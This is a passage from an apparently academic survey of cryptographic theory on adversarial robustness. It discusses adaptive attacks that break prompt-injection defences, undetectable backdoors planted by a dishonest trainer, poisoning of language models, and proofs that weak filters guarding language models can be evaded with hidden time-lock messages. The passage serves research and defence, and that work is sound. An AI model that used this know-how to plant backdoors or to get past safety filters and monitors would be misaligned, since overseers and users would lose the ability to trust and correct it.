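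Nasr and colleagues argue that language-model research then went backwards, as designers returned to testing defences against fixed collections of old attacks. Most of the twelve defences they tested were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Two that reword the prompt let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but over 95% of attacks adapted to them. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition, and they succeeded in every scenario.

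Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how much computation their attacks used. They accept that a defence may rest on computational hardness, but say that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors is not hard to break in the cryptographic sense.

Simple image defences have worked no better when used to protect AI agents that read web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested compressing the page image and, separately, adding random noise to it. The agent's accuracy was about 40% with either defence when the attacker didn't know about it, but fell to 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise when the attacker did. The test used only 60 pages, so each figure is uncertain by several points or more, but the drops are far larger.

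Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own, now looks too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 working implementations of published image defences, plus 24 simplified ones from a self-study course, and had AI agents attack them. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their agents together broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. A successful attack doesn't definitively break a defence, since some implementations may not show the defence at its best.

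More recent agents also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing attacks on language models. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* had coding assistants read the code of three recent prompt-injection defences and write attacks tailored to them, which raised attack success by as much as 50 to 60%.

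At least one recent result favours the defender. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to test nine defence configurations meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

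In *AutoPI* (2026), none of four adaptive attackers broke more than 6.2% of the test scenarios on Haiku 5.5, which its developer had trained to resist injection. *AutoPI* also notes that three defences built into the system around a model had each held an earlier adaptive attack to single-digit success rates, but its own attacker doesn't adjust to those defences. A few months earlier, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) had argued that nobody yet knew whether defences that check an agent's actions would survive a strong attack optimised against them, and published a protocol to test this.

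Scores like these depend on the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the same defending models resist less well as the attacking model gets stronger. An unchanged defence can therefore pass a test this year and fail it next year, whereas a proof covering every attacker within a resource bound would still hold against new attackers within that bound.

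### Small chances and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) extends the same example to 400 attempts, where the chance is 98%. An attacker who breaks 6.2% of scenarios, as in *AutoPI*, and plants its text in front of 11 randomly chosen users has about an even chance of succeeding with at least one.

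A defence that leaks nothing in testing may still leak under repeated attack. If 15,000 attacks produce no leaks, the success rate could still be as high as 0.02% per attack, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 15,000 attacks would have a 95% chance of producing at least one leak.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p is constant. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that adaptive attempts needn't satisfy these conditions, and that averaging over different requests gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of all requests succeed 2% of the time per attempt and the other half never succeed. The average is 1%, from which the formula predicts 63% success after 100 attempts, but the attacker succeeds on only about 43% of requests. Errors in judging also accumulate. If an automated judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as successes, it has a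 63% chance of making at least one such error in 100 harmless answers. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to rule out flaws in the scoring.

Security proofs use the bound m·p from the forgery game, which holds even when the attempts depend on one another, as long as each attempt succeeds with probability at most p. If p = 2⁻ᵏ and k = 128, an attacker who makes k⁵ attempts (2³⁵, or about 34 billion) has at most a 2³⁵ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁹³ chance of succeeding even once. But if p = 1/k¹⁰, an attacker who makes k¹⁰ independent attempts, which is still a polynomial number, again has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

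### Bloom filters as a solved case

For at least one kind of program that makes errors by design, there is a security definition that covers both forms of adaptivity and a construction proved to meet it. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) studies the Bloom filter, a data structure that saves memory by storing a set S approximately. The filter always answers "yes" for a member of S, and for anything else it gives a false positive, a wrong "yes", with probability at most ε.

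The original Bloom filter is a row of bits, all initially 0, and a few hash functions that map any item to positions in the row. Adding an item sets its positions to 1. A query for an item returns "yes" if all its positions hold a 1. Suppose "apple" has positions 2 and 7, and "pear" has positions 4 and 7. After both are added, a query for "plum", with positions 2 and 4, returns "yes" although nobody added it.

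Any Bloom filter for n items needs roughly n log₂(1/ε) bits, where ε is the false-positive rate. A million email addresses with ε = 0.1% take about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Storing the addresses themselves at 20 bytes each would take 20 megabytes.

The ordinary guarantee assumes that each query is fixed before the filter draws its random bits. Naor and Yogev give the example of a spam filter that keeps its list of approved senders this way. A spammer can send messages to an account of his own from various addresses, see which get through, and use the answers to predict many more that will. Their game covers this attacker:

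1. The attacker chooses a set S of n items.
2. The challenger builds a filter for S with fresh random bits and keeps its contents secret.
3. The attacker submits up to t items, one after another, and sees each answer before choosing the next.
4. The attacker outputs an item x*. It wins if x* is not in S, it never submitted x* in step 3, and the filter answers "yes" to x*.

The filter is resilient if every polynomial-time attacker wins with probability at most ε, and strongly resilient if this holds for every polynomial t. The baseline is the filter's permitted error rate, much as Garg and colleagues' baseline is a classifier's ordinary error. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) describes a later game by Naor and Oved that unifies several such definitions.

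Naor and Yogev prove that strongly resilient filters that save memory exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs, and most of cryptography depends on such functions existing.

To build a resilient filter, the designer adds a pseudorandom permutation, a keyed shuffle of all possible items that no efficient attacker can tell from a truly random one. It can be built from one-way functions. The filter shuffles every item with its secret key before storing it or looking it up. If the shuffle were truly random, each new query would land on a random unused item, so earlier answers would barely help the attacker choose x*. An attacker who did noticeably better against the real filter could therefore tell the two shuffles apart, which contradicts the assumption. The key adds only λ bits of memory, where λ is the security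 parameter, and the bound on the attacker's chance of winning rises from ε by a negligible amount. With the standard cipher AES as the shuffle, the filter runs about as fast as an insecure one.

The other direction of the proof is an attack that uses a substitute filter. The attacker queries random items and looks for a set and random bits that would have produced the same answers. If one-way functions don't exist, it can do this efficiently, because it can invert the function that maps a set and random bits to answers. It builds the substitute filter from the set and bits it finds, searches that filter for a false positive, and submits the result.

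Experiments show transfer from a substitute classifier to the real one, but here it follows from a counting argument. A filter with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible contents. Contents that disagree with the real ones on a fraction δ of all items match the filter's answers to t random queries with probability at most (1 − δ)ᵗ. The chance that any such contents match all t answers is therefore at most 2ᵐ(1 − δ)ᵗ, which is tiny once t reaches m/δ. The attacker sets δ well below the filter's false-positive rate, so most false positives of the attacker's copy are also false positives of the original. For the list of a million addresses, this takes on the order of ten billion queries. The attacker can fix all of them in advance, so banning adaptive queries would not stop the attack.

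Naor and Yogev extend the result to filters that rewrite their memory after each query or use fresh randomness to answer it, so these filters need one-way functions too. Against attackers with unlimited computing time, they construct a filter that resists t queries with memory proportional to n log₂(1/ε) + t, so the memory required grows linearly with the number of queries.

This problem is easier than classification in several ways. An item is either in S or not, so the correct answer is exact and the challenger can look it up. The defender also controls where the errors fall, because false positives result from random bits the filter generates, and a secret shuffle can make their locations unpredictable. A classifier's errors come largely from its training data and method, which an attacker can imitate.

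A Bloom filter does not need to treat similar items alike, but a classifier has to recognise a cat in a photograph it has never seen. Shuffling the classifier's inputs with a pseudorandom permutation would turn two nearly identical photographs into unrelated noise, leaving no pattern to learn. A keyed function that kept similar images similar, such as a distance-preserving hash, would need its own hardness assumption.

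Finally, the winning rule in step 4 excludes items the attacker has already submitted. Naor and Yogev can justify this because a mail service can block an address after its first abuse, and a web cache stores a page after the first failed lookup. An altered photograph that fools a classifier once will usually fool it again, so Garg and colleagues let the attacker submit a candidate it has already tested. Under their rule, an attacker who tried a thousand random items would beat a Bloom filter with ε = 0.1% about 63% of the time.

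## How much computation the defender has

The security definition for Naor and Yogev's Bloom filter can largely ignore the defender's computing time, because the filter only has to shuffle an item and look up a few bits. A definition for classifiers has to account for that time, because someone must train the classifier and run it on every input, and a customer who didn't train it may want to inspect it first. An inspector with unlimited time could try every allowed change to every input. With realistic limits, inspectors, trainers and filters can all fail in ways that a definition doesn't cover if it bounds only the attacker's computation.

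### Backdoors that an inspector cannot detect

In Garg and colleagues' game, the challenger trains the classifier honestly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a dishonest trainer. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it kept back. But the company may have built in a backdoor, a hidden way to change the classifier's answers. It could then sell applicants advice on which final digits of the requested amount to change to get the loan approved.

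Let Train be the honest training algorithm, which outputs a classifier h with labels 1 and −1. A backdoor consists of two algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor is a dishonest training algorithm that outputs a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ with h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time inspector can distinguish h̃ from h with more than a negligible advantage. Here "black-box" and "white-box" describe the inspector's access, not the attacker's.

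If one-way functions exist, any training algorithm can be given a backdoor that an inspector with black-box access can't detect. The proof builds the backdoor from digital signatures, so seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't help someone without the key make a new one. However, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that an inspector who reads the weights can easily find the part that checks signatures.

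The white-box theorem covers a training method called Random Fourier Features, which draws the first layer of a network at random and trains only the output layer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, a dishonest trainer can give the method a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the prescribed program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To trigger the backdoor, Activate needs to change only about d^ε of an input's d numbers, for any fixed ε above zero. With a million numbers and ε = ¼, that is about 32. This backdoor is easier to copy than the one based on signatures, because anyone who compares a single backdoored input with its original can backdoor other inputs.

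### What the theorem means for certification

Suppose that Train always produces classifiers without adversarial examples, and that it has an undetectable backdoor. Then every input to the backdoored classifier h̃ has an adversarial example, yet no efficient inspector can tell h̃ from the robust classifier h. An inspector that certifies whether finished classifiers are robust is complete if it approves every robust one and sound if it rejects all others. No efficient inspector can be both, because it would approve h and reject h̃, and so tell them apart.

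Giving up completeness doesn't help the inspector here. A sound inspector never approves h̃, and since it cannot distinguish h from h̃, it can approve h with only negligible probability. It follows that if a fast and sound certification method approves a fair share of the classifiers that some training method produces, then that training method has no white-box undetectable backdoor whose changes stay within the certified distance.

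Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues write that their argument covers any robust training algorithm, present or future. This is true if inspectors can only submit queries, but if they can read the weights, it depends on the training method. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box theorem covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas nobody can write down the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. A 2024 extension uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still impractical, to cover much larger networks, including language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies deeper networks and a stronger property, under which even an inspector with unlimited time cannot reliably detect the backdoor.

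None of this affects a theorem that a certain training method produces robust classifiers when run honestly, but a customer who relies on such a theorem needs evidence that the trainer was honest. Cryptographic proofs can show that the trainer ran a given program on given data, though they require considerable extra computation. The white-box theorem implies that such a proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The customer could supply them, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest. Such a proof protects a customer who is only renting computing power, but it helps much less if the customer also depends on the trainer to choose the method.

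The signature backdoor also shows a gap in the definition of computational robustness. If Train produces robust classifiers, the backdoored version has an adversarial example near every input, but nobody without the key can find one efficiently. The backdoored classifier therefore counts as computationally robust against everyone except the trainer and any of the trainer's customers who have the key. A definition for outsourced training has to count the trainer as a possible attacker.

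### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who trains a classifier further may not remove its backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that it gives the same answers as before and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, leaves it unchanged.

Smoothing works better. The customer adds random noise to each input several times and averages the classifier's answers, so a small change to the input can't change the result much, whoever trained the classifier. This protects only against changes up to a size the customer chooses, and choosing a larger size lowers accuracy more. A trainer who knows that limit can plan for changes that exceed it.

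Smoothing doesn't protect against every kind of backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that trains a fraud detector for the US tax authority and secretly arranges for it to clear a list of favoured people. The company can make the detector wrong on every input close to a favoured person's tax return while hardly changing its overall accuracy. Averaging the detector's outputs over those inputs, as smoothing does, then gives the wrong answer too.

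Their own method relies on self-correction, an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 58, a user can pick a random number, say 90, and ask the program for 27 + 90, which is 17, then for 58 − 90, which is 68, and finally for 17 + 68, which is 85. Each of the three answers has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the whole calculation fails at most about 45% of the time. If the user repeats it with new random numbers and takes the most common result, an error becomes very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

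Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues similarly define a secure "mitigator". Given any accurate model, backdoored or not, it must produce essentially the same output as an independently produced clean model. They construct such mitigators for tasks where the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The mitigator needs only query access, and the proofs rely only on properties of the suspect model that the customer can check directly. All the unverified assumptions concern the true labels, which is appropriate because a dishonest trainer can't change them. But these assumptions also limit the result, since nobody has shown that the labels of photographs have such a structure.

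Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) define a related game in which the attacker chooses the true labelling rule, but the input that triggers the backdoor is random. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a defender with unlimited time can win this game exactly when the class of possible rules is learnable. Under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient defender cannot win it for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. So whether a defence exists can depend on the defender's computing time, even if the attacker's powers stay the same.

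Some attackers plant backdoors by poisoning, which means adding labelled examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) uses the term "verifier" for the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor. If training on poisoned examples installs the verifier, then the verifier can be learned from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers can learn it by running the same training. Poisoning can't install a verifier that is too hard to learn.

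Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

Kaneko's result is compatible with the 2022 theorems, because the backdoors in those theorems enter through the random numbers or directly through the weights, and his definition of poisoning excludes both. It also excludes training inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key. His result requires the defender to already have a representative set of labelled triggers, which an attacker can make hard to collect by using the triggers rarely. The result concerns only reconstructing the verifier, and doesn't show how to detect a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

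### Attacks that look like ordinary data

An inspector judges a classifier before anyone uses it, but a defender can also try to recognise attacks as they arrive. The outcome again depends on how much computation each side has. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of an adversarial defence, a transferable attack and a watermark. Gluch and colleagues' later transferable attack grew out of this result. It makes every defender within a size limit err on inputs that the defender can't tell from natural ones.

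A watermark in this sense is a backdoor used to prove ownership. The owner trains a classifier with error at most ε and prepares a batch of test inputs. Someone who copies the classifier but has much less computing power than the owner can't tell these inputs from natural data. Even after modifying the copy, they get more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs wrong. An independent developer with the owner's resources can train a model from scratch that makes fewer mistakes, so the owner can identify a copy by its error rate on these inputs.

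The paper also gives defenders a rule of thumb. If the attacker can run T steps of computation, a defender who can run about T² will find a defence whenever one exists, and failure suggests that the task has a transferable attack. The rule is asymptotic, and in practice T² can be too large to be practical. An attacker with a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second can perform about 10²⁰ in a day. The defender would then need about 10⁴⁰ operations, which would take a million such chips roughly 300 billion years.

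In the current version of their work, Gluch and colleagues show that the watermark isn't needed as a third case, because they can convert it into a transferable attack against the same defenders. Converting the old proof directly gives much weaker guarantees. For attacks that cause equally many errors, it allows the rates at which defenders flag attacks and natural inputs to differ by 58 percentage points instead of 2.

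The new proof uses a table with a row for every small attacker and a column for every small defender. Each entry is the defender's chance of answering correctly against that attacker plus its ability to tell the attack from natural data. The attacker wants a low entry and the defender a high one. If both sides may choose at random among their options, then by von Neumann's min-max theorem it makes no difference who commits first. Either one mixture of attackers does well against every small defender, which is a transferable attack, or one mixture of defenders does well against every small attacker, which leads to a defence.

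This argument turns "for every attacker, some defence stops it" into "one defence stops every attacker", but the winner needs more computation than its opponents. The winning mixture must contain a number of circuits that grows roughly with the size of each one, so the winner's size must be about the square of its opponents' size.

The last step of the proof works only for classification. The published defence flags an input when the mixture of defenders and the published model give different labels. Since only one label is correct, a disagreement means that at least one is wrong. When a question has many valid answers, two different answers may both be right.

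For such generative tasks the dichotomy can fail. Under several strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task that has neither a transferable attack nor a fixed defence when the gap in computation is somewhat less than quadratic. Each question is a stage in a long step-by-step calculation, and any sufficiently later stage is a valid answer. A published model can't keep supplying stages beyond those its training reached, so an attacker can find questions it fails on. An "active" defender, who computes after seeing the question, can continue the calculation from there. After about S steps of training, it needs only about √S more (ignoring smaller factors) to withstand attackers of size S. Attackers much smaller than S defeat any fixed model that takes little enough computation to run.

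Gluch and colleagues connect this to experiments in which reasoning models resisted attacks better when they computed longer before answering. The connection is loose, because the active defender in the proof carries out a separate calculation and never uses the trained model. They also cite a 2022 evaluation of image defences that do extra computation on each input. None of these defences improved on fixed ones.

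### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companies often place a small filter that uses little computation in front of a large language model to reject harmful prompts. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on such filters, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that the sender can lock quickly but that take anyone else a preset number of steps to open, even with many computers working in parallel.

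The theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. For each such source, there is a language model and an efficient source of adversarial prompts that make the model give harmful answers. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from the innocent ones, because they contain a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The attacker and the model share no secret, and the theorem holds for any definition of "harmful".

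The words "there is a language model" limit the theorem's scope. The model in the proof has a special mode that opens puzzles and follows the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues defend this construction by saying that an outside party who can't see a model's weights needs a filter that works for every model. That fairly describes a regulator who wants to approve one filter for the whole industry. The theorem doesn't show that a filter designed for a particular model must fail, and it doesn't cover prompt filters with as much computing time as the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) said that systems like ChatGPT can never be completely safe, which goes well beyond the theorem.

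Ball and colleagues prove that a prompt filter meant to work for every model can't be much weaker than the model. They conclude that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability, which is a broader claim than the proof supports. The proof also doesn't show that equal resources would be enough. Another of their theorems shows that filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them also fail if watermarks exist that survive the same kinds of rewriting.

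Filters can also examine the model's answers. Such a filter is trivial to build if a program can easily recognise harm, as with the ordinary code that stopped a model from revealing secrets in 15,000 attacks. Ball and colleagues therefore consider harm that is difficult to recognise. They represent it with a "harmfulness oracle", which scores each answer by its eventual effects and which neither the model nor the filter can access. They prove that for any language model, there are a modified model and a modified oracle such that the oracle scores the modified model's answers to harmful prompts as harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish those answers from the original model's answer to some fixed prompt. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model.

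Villa, Kohno and colleagues object to this second theorem in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). They designed the AIOracle game, in which a predicate φ determines whether an answer is valid. In their terms, the proof changes the model and φ together, so that the model can pass the new φ a hidden message that the filter can't read. The new φ may then reject answers to innocent prompts, so the system fails with no attacker present, which violates their completeness requirement.

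The objection is partly right, because the theorem doesn't show that any fixed notion of harm is hard to filter. Ball and colleagues point out that anyone willing to do the computation can open the hidden message without a shared secret. But in their proof, opening it takes time exponential in the model's running time, so no real reader could act on it. If opening it took less time, a patient reader could do it, but so could a filter with as much time as that reader. The theorem is best read as a limit on filters that must anticipate harm requiring far more computation than they have.

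The objection doesn't affect the theorem about prompts. Villa and colleagues cite the same work to suggest that the checker in their generator-and-checker design may need to be about as complex as the generator.

### Artificial tasks and natural ones

Many of these proofs build cryptography into the task or the model. In the simplest classification task for which Gluch and colleagues prove a transferable attack, every input contains an unencrypted label and an encrypted one, and the encrypted label is correct. The two always agree in natural data, so the task is trivial to learn. If an attacker submits inputs where they disagree, a defender without the decryption key does little better than guessing and can't tell that anything is wrong.

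They also show how to attach an encrypted part to any classification task, without changing the labels of natural inputs, so that the extended task has a transferable attack. Applying this to photographs proves that high accuracy on natural data doesn't rule out such an attack. The attack changes only the attached part, so the result provides no information about photographs themselves.

One contrived language model is enough to refute the claim that a weak filter can protect every model, just as one contrived program was enough to show that no ideal obfuscator works for all programs. A claim about a particular classifier or filter needs separate evidence. The white-box backdoor is closer to practice than the other constructions, since it uses an existing training method and works with any data. But it applies to networks far simpler than those companies deploy.

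The dichotomy between attacks and defences also covers natural tasks, and *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* helps narrow down which case applies. A task whose class of labelling rules has bounded VC dimension has a defence even against attackers with unlimited time. A task with a transferable attack must be complex enough to yield a cryptographic primitive, a basic building block of cryptography. The adversarial examples that transfer between today's image classifiers don't establish that image classification has a transferable attack in this sense, because the definition requires an attack to fool every defender within the size limit, including those that nobody has built.

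## Which problem is assumed to be hard

Naor and Yogev could base their Bloom filter on one-way functions, which nearly all cryptographers believe exist. Choosing a problem is harder for a classifier's designer, who needs one that efficient attackers can't solve and a proof that fooling the classifier would solve it. For most problems that cryptographers believe are hard, nobody has such a proof.

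### What makes an assumption useful

Naor's grades measure how easily somebody could show that an assumption is false. An assumption should also be independent of the scheme it supports, a principle that Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai put first in a 2016 position paper on cryptographic assumptions. If a designer assumes that no efficient attacker can find adversarial examples for a new classifier, the security proof takes one line, and anybody can still refute the assumption by winning the game. But only people interested in that classifier have a reason to try, whereas mathematicians were interested in factoring long before anyone built signatures on it.

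The problem must also be assumed hard on random instances. Half of all whole numbers are even, so anyone can find a factor of those. Factoring is still useful to cryptographers because multiplying two large random primes nearly always gives a number that seems hard to factor. The Merkle-Hellman knapsack scheme lacked this property. It relied on the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total, which is very hard in general. But its keys were easy instances in disguise, and Shamir found a way to recover the easy instances.

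### Why NP-hardness does not protect a trained network

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check efficiently. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving every instance of it could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

Finding adversarial examples is NP-hard in general, because a neural network can compute any Boolean formula (true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not"). For any such formula, there is a network that reads a string of bits and answers "toaster" if they satisfy the formula and "cat" otherwise. If the attacker can change any number of bits, turning "cat" into "toaster" means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula. A program that could find an adversarial example for every network that has one could therefore find a satisfying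 assignment for every satisfiable formula, which is NP-hard.

This hardness result shows only that, if P ≠ NP, every efficient attack fails on some network and input. Those networks might all resemble the one above, which was hand-built around a difficult formula. A real attacker faces a trained network and doesn't need to succeed on every input. For example, an attack that fails on 40% of inputs still wins the security game 60% of the time.

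Worst-case hardness is a bigger obstacle for the defender. A certifier that efficiently gave the right answer for every network and input could also be used to efficiently decide whether any given Boolean formula is satisfiable. So if P ≠ NP, every efficient certifier must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

For some lattice problems, cryptographers have proved that anyone who can solve random instances can also solve the hardest instances of a related problem. Nobody has a comparable proof for the problem of finding adversarial examples for trained networks.

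### Why a computational advantage needs a hard problem

Garg and colleagues' signature-based classifier resists efficient attackers but not unbounded ones. They also prove a converse, that any such difference between attackers requires a problem in NP that is hard on average.

Suppose efficient attackers win at most a share α of games against some efficient learner, unbounded attackers win at least a share β, and β − α is at least one over some polynomial in n. Suppose also that programs can efficiently draw examples from D and measure distances. Then some efficient program generates Boolean formulas that are satisfiable with all but negligible probability, but for which every efficient solver finds a satisfying assignment with only negligible probability.

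The proof builds this program from the security game. Take α = 5% and β = 60% as an example.

1. The program plays the challenger. It trains a classifier h and draws a fresh example (x, y).
2. It writes the statement "some x′ within distance b of x fools h" as a Boolean formula. The Cook-Levin theorem supplies a standard translation for any condition that a program can check efficiently. A satisfying assignment spells out the adversarial example, so the formula is satisfiable at least 60% of the time, but an efficient solver succeeds at most 5% of the time.
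3. It repeats the first two steps 100 times and writes a combined formula, which says that at least 33 of the 100 formulas are satisfiable. At least 60 are satisfiable on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the combined formula is almost always satisfiable.
4. It prints many combined formulas together and asks for solutions to all of them.

Step 3 needs an argument because the solver may not treat the 100 formulas separately. If it solves the combined formula with probability s, someone can use it on one particular formula by mixing that formula with 99 others in random order. The solver can't distinguish the outside formula from the rest, so it solves that one with probability at least 0.33s. That probability can't exceed 5%, so s is at most about 15%. In step 4, a known amplification theorem shows that requiring many solutions at once makes the solver's chance of success negligible.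 If the attempts were independent, twenty combined formulas would reduce it to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

A proof that such formulas exist would also prove P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. Until somebody does, any proof that a classifier benefits from its attackers' limited computing time must rely on an unproved assumption.

Each formula contains a full description of h, so the solver has white-box access, whereas the attacker in the game can only query h. The argument therefore works only for learners that resist white-box attackers. For example, a learner could pick a random 128-bit password and make h wrong on every input that ends with it. An unbounded attacker allowed 128 changes can try every ending and always win. An efficient attacker limited to queries will practically never guess the password, even if every problem in NP is easy. This gap comes from hidden information rather than a hard problem,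 and it disappears if the attacker can read the weights.

Garg and colleagues left open whether a gap of this kind also implies that one-way functions exist. A one-way function lets someone create a puzzle together with its answer, by choosing a random input and publishing the output. The program above creates puzzles without their answers, because the challenger knows h, x and y but not the adversarial example. Such puzzles could be hard for everyone, including their creator, and so be useless for building signatures or encryption. A trainer who plants a backdoor, by contrast, can produce both the classifier and an adversarial example for it. For Bloom filters, the implication does hold, because Naor and Yogev's attack works whenever one-way functions don't exist.

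### Tasks where no assumption can help

For some tasks, efficient attackers succeed no matter which problems are hard. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves this for inputs whose parts are drawn independently (product distributions), with changes measured in Hamming distance.

A series of 10,000 fair coin tosses comes from a product distribution. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly when at least 5,083 tosses come up heads, which happens about 5% of the time. A typical series has about 5,000 heads, so an attacker can cause an error by changing about 83 tosses. Even a series with an unusually low 4,850 heads needs only 233 changes. Earlier work had proved a similar result for every set of errors, however irregular: if the errors make up a constant share of all inputs, nearly every input lies within roughly √n changes of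 an error, where n is the length of the input.

The earlier result showed only that the changes exist. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody show how to find them in polynomial time, using an idea from attacks on coin-tossing protocols. Roughly, the attacker estimates how each part of the input affects the chance of an error, and replaces a part when doing so raises that chance enough. Independence helps because the attacker can sample the remaining parts afresh, however it changed the earlier ones. The attacker needs to query the classifier and the true labelling rule and to draw fresh inputs, but it doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. It changes on the order of √n parts and succeeds with probability close to 1.

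The proof doesn't rely on any problem being hard, so no hardness assumption, whether about factoring or lattices, can protect a classifier in this setting. But the theorem applies only when the classifier's initial error is not too small and the attacker's budget is on the order of √n. Most importantly, it requires inputs from a product distribution, where each pixel is independent of the others, and neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to match. Garg and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't cover distances measured by the largest change to any one number. It also doesn't apply to their own construction, because each input contains a signature that depends on the rest of the input.

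Independence is much more plausible for training data, since learning theory usually assumes that examples are drawn independently. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody use the same technique to prove that an efficient attacker can poison a training set of m examples by replacing about √m of them (a thousand in a million) with other, correctly labelled ones. If the learner already has a constant chance of getting a particular test input wrong, the attack raises that chance to nearly 1. The result holds for any distribution of examples, including photographs, as long as the draws are independent and the learner is deterministic.

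### Standard cryptographic assumptions

Factoring, inverting one-way functions and the standard lattice problems meet all the criteria, and cryptographers have studied them for decades. If a classifier's robustness followed from the hardness of one of them, it would be about as well supported as the security of a modern signature scheme. But a reduction has to turn an adversarial example into a solution to the hard problem, and a misclassified image doesn't reveal a number's factors. Garg and colleagues get around this by adding signatures to the inputs, so that fooling the classifier requires forging a signature.

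The same assumptions can also work against the defender. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* outlines a construction from earlier papers that starts with a task no efficient learner can master, because a pseudorandom function generates its labels. (Without the function's secret key, no efficient program can tell its outputs from random ones.) The construction encodes each input so that it can be recovered after a few bit changes, then appends the correct label as a final bit.

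A classifier that reads only the final bit is always right on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can defeat it by flipping that bit. A robust classifier exists, because someone with the key could ignore the final bit, decode the rest and compute the label. But a learner that efficiently found such a classifier would also have learned the original task, which is assumed to be hard. So one-way functions, which make signatures possible, also create tasks where accuracy is easy but no efficient learner can achieve robustness.

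### A limit on memory instead of time

Cryptographers sometimes assume that an attacker has limited memory but unlimited computing time. In this "bounded storage" model, two people can agree on a secret key without any hardness assumption. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* uses techniques from this field in a problem that involves many secret keys, but there the limit applies to the classifier's memory and can make robustness impossible.

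In a small version of the problem, each input contains the correct label encrypted three times, under three different, very long keys. The distance measure protects two of the ciphertexts and lets the attacker replace the third. A classifier that stores all three keys can decrypt everything and take a majority vote. A classifier with room for only one key is safe if it knows in advance which ciphertexts the distance will protect, because it can store the key for one of those. If somebody chooses the distance after training, the attacker can replace the one ciphertext the classifier can read.

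In the full version, one example has inputs of about 10⁷ bits. A model of 10¹⁰ bits (1.25 gigabytes) is enough when the distance is known in advance, but no model under 2.5 × 10¹² bits is robust when the distance is given only later. The memory part of the proof is a simple counting argument, since a model can't store more random key bits than its size allows. The proof still needs a standard hardness assumption, because otherwise the classifier might decrypt the labels without the keys.

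A memory limit on the classifier is an attractive assumption because anyone can check a model's file size. The result suggests that it is risky to train a compact model before deciding which changes it must withstand. Limiting the attacker's memory would probably help less, at least under white-box access, because the attacker can reread the weights as needed.

### New assumptions about geometry

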